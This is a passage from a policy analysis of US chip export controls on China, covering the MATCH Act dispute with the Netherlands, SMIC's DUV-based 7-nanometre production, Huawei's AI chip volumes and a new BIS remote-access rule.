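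He was less tentative about the complexity of the rules, which he ranked among the most complicated export controls ever published. Exporters will accidentally break controls they cannot understand, and BIS had received no matching increase in money to train them.

### Why allied audiences were unconvinced

Wolf speaks regularly at export-control conferences in allied countries, and he told the commission that most people he met there did not see a security reason for the American controls. He heard their view summarized as "North Korea is a threat. China is a market," and they asked him what 128-layer memory had to do with a nuclear weapon.

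Wolf traced this to an older idea of what export controls are for. Since the 1990s most governments have controlled an item only if it has a direct, identifiable connection with a weapon. A deposition machine has no such connection, so when the United States restricts it, people trained in the older system look for a hidden motive, and most conclude that it is industrial policy to benefit American companies. Wolf told them that he advises many such companies and knows this is false, but that probably does not reassure anyone who already suspects it. The table above is a better answer because it shows that the controls forbid American toolmakers to service machines that their rivals may service freely, which a policy meant to enrich them would hardly do.

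He answered these audiences with the reasoning in the Lawfare article, which works back from a modern weapon to the chipmaking machines and the engineers who service them. Most listeners told him they understood the American motive better after hearing it.

Some listeners understood the argument for the controls but kept quiet because the American controls were good for their own country's companies. Others thought the Chinese market was too large for any ally to accept equally broad controls, or that Washington had spurred Chinese development by announcing its aims so publicly. These listeners matter most for policy because a better explanation will not change their minds. Foreign officials attended these conferences alongside academics, journalists and people from industry, but Wolf assumed that governments talk more frankly in private. He thought allied defence ministries should join those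 private talks, because in most allied countries trade and foreign ministries run export controls largely without the military.

Allied law was another obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than it seemed. In 2023 Wolf had testified that Japan, the Netherlands and the other allies lacked the broad American powers to control unlisted goods, their citizens' services and named foreign companies. Within months, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting machines that none of the four multilateral regimes listed, so governments that wanted to restrict such machines had evidently found the authority to do so. Services are harder to control because the American restriction rests on a claimed link to weapons of mass destruction, and Wolf says no other country is willing to make that claim.

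### Persuasion or compulsion

Wolf concluded that the allies must come to believe the controls serve their own security. He argued that no government will restrict its own companies just to help American ones. He wanted a special envoy whose only job would be to travel between allied capitals, hear their concerns and make the case. He also offered sixteen rewards for countries that joined, including lighter licensing, more work visas and priority for joining the G7, but admitted that most were probably bad ideas for other reasons. Some were meant to compensate the allies for being more exposed than the United States to Chinese retaliation. He suggested joint stockpiles of critical minerals in case Beijing cut off supplies.

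He left some room for pressure, saying that shared controls cannot come "solely" from leverage and arm-twisting. One of his sixteen ideas was to keep requiring licences for exports to allies until they adopted the same controls. In a footnote, he also suggested a presumption that American law covers any foreign product containing a chip if it is going to a buyer or use that the foreign direct product rules prohibit. Since every chip factory uses some American equipment and nearly every modern machine contains chips, the presumption would make it much easier to apply American law to a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker.

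In December 2024, BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other partners. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, would extend the rule to those allies. The case for doing so is that the United States has given persuasion enough time. Congress set a rough deadline in the 2018 export-control law, which calls for unilateral controls on emerging technologies to become multilateral within three years unless there is a good reason to keep them. Three years after October 2022, the allies had common lists of machines, but the unlisted machine and the service contract in the example were still open to the rival.

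### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close that gap. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, sponsors the House version, H.R. 8170. The bill would ban DUV lithography exports to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

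The allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. In a version of the bill that Baumgartner filed in June with the Rules Committee of the US House of Representatives, these include refusing by default any covered export to key Chinese chip factories and requiring a licence to service equipment there. After 120 days the administration would report to Congress on its diplomacy. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, if an ally had not complied by the deadline, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction to all of that ally's chipmaking tools built with American technology.

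These are nearly the same gaps that Wolf listed in 2024, and the bill would close them by the means he trusted least. It would also bind future presidents. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the bill's restrictions as nearly permanent, whereas any administration can change the existing controls at will. A threat that the president cannot withdraw is more credible to the Dutch government, but it leaves American negotiators with less to offer, because they could no longer trade an exemption for partial cooperation.

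Dutch ministers visited Washington twice in a short period to discuss the bill, the second time in June. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as mainly irritated by his talks there. The Dutch object mainly to the US deciding for them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, the foreign ministry holds that each country sets its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma told parliament in late November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China.

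China provided nearly 15 percent of ASML's revenue when Rasser and Wolf wrote, and nearly a third in 2025, so the controls of 2023 had left most of the trade open. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. But ASML can bear the loss better than it could have in 2022. It expects China's share to be about 20 percent in 2026, and Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, reports record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion, more than double the year before. Demand for AI chips has provided much of the replacement business that Rasser and Wolf had wanted Washington to promise ASML. Dutch resistance has hardened anyway, so lost revenue cannot be the whole objection.

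ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales only makes Chinese competitors build their own tools faster. ASML gains if Congress believes this, but he could still be right. Japan has the same interest through Tokyo Electron and other toolmakers, and the 150-day deadline would apply to it too. Rasser and Wolf judged Tokyo in 2022 to be sympathetic but unwilling to act without the Dutch, which suggests that a Dutch refusal would make Japanese compliance harder to get.

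The supporters' strongest point is that ASML could not soon do without American technology, since the light sources for its machines come from its own plant in San Diego. It would therefore probably have to obey an American rule even if the Dutch government objected. Over time, though, a company forced to comply has good reason to remove American parts, and its government has little reason to help enforce the rule. The bill's Senate sponsors have not made it easier to persuade the allies by announcing it as a way to level the global playing field for American technology, which is close to the motive Wolf's audiences already suspected.

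By August, supporters were trying to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Semafor reported that three conservative groups had urged the House leadership to keep it in the final text, and that the White House opposed it. The bill gained support in November after press reports of suspected Chinese spying connected with Nvidia, which does not make chipmaking machines.

European opposition to the bill grew as the vote approached. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, voiced serious concerns. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute, quotes the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise". The Dutch parliament then wrote to American lawmakers. Its members argued that Washington risked undermining the technological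 lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On 4 December Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress. The bill had not yet become law, but the Dutch cabinet was already preparing in case it did.

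## Whether the controls hold back Chinese chipmaking

SMIC has already got past 16/14 nanometres, where BIS tried to stop it, using the DUV machines that Washington and The Hague are arguing about. Rasser and Wolf saw "ample reason" to expect that the administration would largely achieve its objectives, but SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor, and SMIC now mass-produces a denser version of the process, called N+3. The controls may still have slowed China a good deal, and most of the argument since has been about how much.

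### Seven nanometres without EUV

SMIC makes these chips with immersion DUV machines, which shine light through a layer of water to sharpen the image. One exposure still cannot print lines as close together as a 7-nanometre chip needs, so the factory splits the pattern between exposures. Suppose the lines must be 40 nanometres apart, but one exposure can print them only 80 apart. The factory prints every second line, then exposes the same layer again, shifted by 40 nanometres, to print the rest. An EUV machine would print the layer in one exposure.

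In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7-nanometre chip. About a dozen layers are fine enough to need two to four exposures each. They estimate that Chinese factories therefore need one and a half to two times as much machine time per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, needs with EUV. Each extra exposure also adds a chance of misplacing a line and spoiling the chip.

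Rasser and Wolf say that the 5-nanometre process SMIC is developing costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, and that as few as 20 percent of its chips work. The cost difference almost certainly isn't per working chip. If 80 percent of TSMC's chips work and SMIC's wafers cost 45 percent more, a 20 percent yield would make each working SMIC chip nearly six times as expensive as TSMC's.

Huawei has adapted to poor yields by designing chips with smaller dies, the pieces of silicon that make up a chip. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400, according to a 2026 report on Huawei's plans by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of good dies is roughly e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of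 the die. A process that yields 20 percent good dies at the larger size would yield about 38 percent at the smaller. However, each chip then has less silicon to compute with.

Node names such as "7 nanometres" no longer correspond to the size of any particular feature, so transistor density is a better guide to progress. Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of the Huawei phone processor also found that SMIC had improved density but remained well behind foreign rivals in efficiency. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade, and TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense throughout.

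Epoch AI also expects Huawei's AI chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The Commerce Department was trying to maintain the same lag in 2001, though in factories rather than chip performance. If Epoch AI is right, the attempt at a freeze has produced roughly the lag that the older policy failed to maintain.

### How many AI chips Huawei can make

China is much further behind in volume. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Huawei's projected output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which gives Huawei less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. These figures make it hard to accept the American Enterprise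 Institute report's statement that SMIC has already sold chips competitive with the frontier.

Many of Huawei's chips also contain foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before BIS restricted HBM in December 2024. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the 1.5 million chips for 2026, about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 750,000 use slower memory that China can make, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

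The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the stronger claim that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia. This is wrong on Epoch AI's main estimate, under which a hundredfold increase would give Huawei the equivalent of 88 million H100s. The claim is about right only for chips with Chinese-made HBM, for which Epoch AI estimates a nearly 200-fold gap in 2026.

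Lithography does not seem to limit Huawei at present. Chinese buyers took 70 percent of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024, or about 90 machines, mostly of the NXT:1980Fi series. According to calculations in the American Enterprise Institute report, these machines alone could support several million 7-nanometre-class wafers. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of the Ascend 950's size, so Huawei would need only about 11,000 wafers to meet its reported target of 1.6 million dies for 2026 if every die worked, and 57,000 if one in five did.

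Yet production capacity is scarce. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call it a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design. The DUV machines may be busy making older chips, or SMIC may lack enough of the other tools that an advanced production line needs. Either way, a ban on further DUV sales would probably take years to reduce Huawei's output. Ending maintenance could reduce it faster, since the machines need specialised servicing about every six months.

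Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia could hold chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. They identified cooling equipment in satellite images and worked out how much power the buildings could use, then estimated which chips would fill them based on what Huawei was selling at the time.

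Horinger alone cannot represent all of China, but only two of the other Chinese sites reviewed in depth were likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in its directory of data centres, projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028. Nearly all the chips now at Horinger are 910Cs, so the site reflects what Huawei obtained from Taiwan and South Korea at least as much as what SMIC can make.

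Chinese demand is well above these quantities. In September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to Shilov's (2026) *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

### The protected market

SMIC's accounts suggest that the controls have also helped Chinese suppliers. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 revenue rose 36.1 percent from a year earlier, net profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million, and factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity. In the third quarter, Chinese customers provided 90.8 percent of sales, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The article cites unnamed industry observers who call the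 shift to domestic chips irreversible, whatever the US government does.

These results are consistent with the evidence that SMIC is far behind. SMIC has gained a protected market like the one Allen foresaw for chip designers, and a company can do very well selling second-rate goods to people who cannot buy better ones. The important question is whether SMIC eventually turns the extra income into better technology.

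Memory gives the clearest sign that China might narrow the gap. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025. Under forecasts that Epoch AI uses, this would rise to 100,000 by the end of 2028, and Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would fall from 73-fold to 11-fold. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that CXMT also announced mass production of its fifth generation of ordinary memory in September 2026.

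But Epoch AI thinks this will not help Huawei catch up. By 2028 Nvidia would get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory, up from nearly three times in 2026, and chips with Chinese HBM would still provide computing equal to only about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. China is further from making its own advanced lithography machines than its own memory. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion machine designed for 28-nanometre chips, but Epoch AI does not expect China to produce advanced machines until after 2030.

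### A study of an earlier rule

The most careful evidence that controls stimulate Chinese innovation comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studies a 2007 rule, not the chip controls. That rule required American exporters to get a licence for certain dual-use goods when they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put them to military use. BIS drafted the rule to cover 77 product categories and dropped 18 after a review. The economists compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the remaining 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, and followed both groups to 2013.

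The affected firms raised their research spending by 49.1 percent relative to the comparison group, and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Patents on the controlled technologies rose by 65.1 percent. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, patents on those goods rose by 361 percent, but only from about 0.02 to 0.09 a year per firm. The affected importers' sales fell by 3.4 percent, so the extra research had not made up for the lost imports.

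When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a closely similar one, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant, though the rise in patenting was. The result for patents on the controlled technologies held under every method. BIS kept products on the list mainly because they were militarily useful, so if Beijing was subsidising militarily useful technology in the same years, Liu and colleagues would have attributed some of the subsidies' effect to the controls.

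Even if the estimates are right, they apply only loosely to chipmaking, because a patent application doesn't show that a firm can build a lithography machine that works all day in a factory. The study does show that losing foreign supplies can push Chinese firms to do more research. Rasser and Wolf mostly treated such research as a matter of Beijing's will and money, but privately owned firms accounted for the response in the study.

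Another of its findings supports controls. Imports of the restricted goods fell by 89.5 percent from the United States and by 55.4 percent from all countries combined, so foreign competitors did not fully replace American suppliers even though the United States had acted alone. Wolf's testimony suggests there would be more substitution. There was probably less because BIS had considered foreign availability in its review and dropped some goods that China could easily buy elsewhere. If so, the result fits Rasser's view that unilateral controls work only at a chokepoint.

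### What China would have made anyway

Nobody can observe how China would have done without the October 2022 rules, and the available comparisons mislead in both directions. Stockpiles make the controls look weaker than they are. Huawei's 2025 output used TSMC dies and Korean memory it had stockpiled earlier, and Epoch AI expects the memory to run out in 2026, so the controls on chips and memory may only now be having their full effect. Continued DUV sales also make the controls harder to assess, because SMIC's progress with ASML's machines is little evidence of how it would have fared if the allies had stopped selling them in 2022.

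Other evidence makes the October rules, which Rasser and Wolf defended, look more important than they were, because at least three other measures contributed to the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. SMIC's greatest technical handicap is its lack of EUV, which dates from a Dutch decision in 2019. Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier because of the American rule of 2020. The shortage of HBM became acute after the restriction of December 2024, although the October rules probably contributed by making it harder for Chinese memory factories to buy equipment.

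The claim that the rules provoked China's drive for self-sufficiency also calls for caution. Beijing set targets for domestic chips in 2015, and in 2022 SMIC was using a 7-nanometre process that it must have developed before the rules came out. The controls gave Chinese firms more reason to buy from one another, but it is unknown how much faster those firms have developed as a result. SMIC's sales are weak evidence because the AI boom has raised demand for chips everywhere.

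### The smaller forecasts

Rasser and Wolf's clearest mistake was about rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. They thought China was unlikely to restrict exports of these metals because doing so would be highly escalatory. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven of them. It was responding to American tariffs, but the restrictions soon affected chip policy too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia GPUs to China to get shipments of essential materials moving again.

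This kind of bargain could undo much of what the controls achieve. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, still presents a "transactional approach" to Beijing as one of Washington's two main options, along with robust enforcement.

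Four of the article's other expectations had these outcomes:

| What Rasser and Wolf expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Officials would watch whether chips with reduced bandwidth, such as Nvidia's A800, could still train leading models | In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange condition, which brought the A800 under control. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on the H800, a similarly reduced chip |
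| The United States would presumably add controls on equipment for advanced memory | In December 2024 BIS restricted HBM itself and more chipmaking tools, including some that factories use for several generations of chips |
| China might undercut foreign producers of older chips | SMIC was raising its wafer prices in August 2026, during a shortage, according to James |
| Researchers would find methods that need less computing | By 2025 Chinese developers had found ways to serve more users per chip, but DeepSeek still ran most of its output on Western hardware, according to SemiAnalysis |

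The reduced-bandwidth chips show how much a badly drawn threshold can weaken the controls. For a year, Nvidia could legally sell China chips good enough to train a strong model. The entry on older chips is weaker evidence, because SMIC is only one company and prices during a shortage are a poor guide to what Chinese factories will charge during a glut.

Rasser and Wolf also pointed out that Chinese developers could rent advanced chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left this gap largely open for four years. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to a company headquartered in China. BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation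 systems of online shops and social media.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, calculated in the same way as the 2022 speed threshold. An H100 has about 16,000 of these units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. A Chinese company could apparently stay below it by renting smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected sites. That would be enough for much everyday work but not for training a leading model, which takes tens of thousands of closely connected chips.

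The rule may also increase demand for Huawei's chips, because developers who lose rented Nvidia hardware will need a replacement. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
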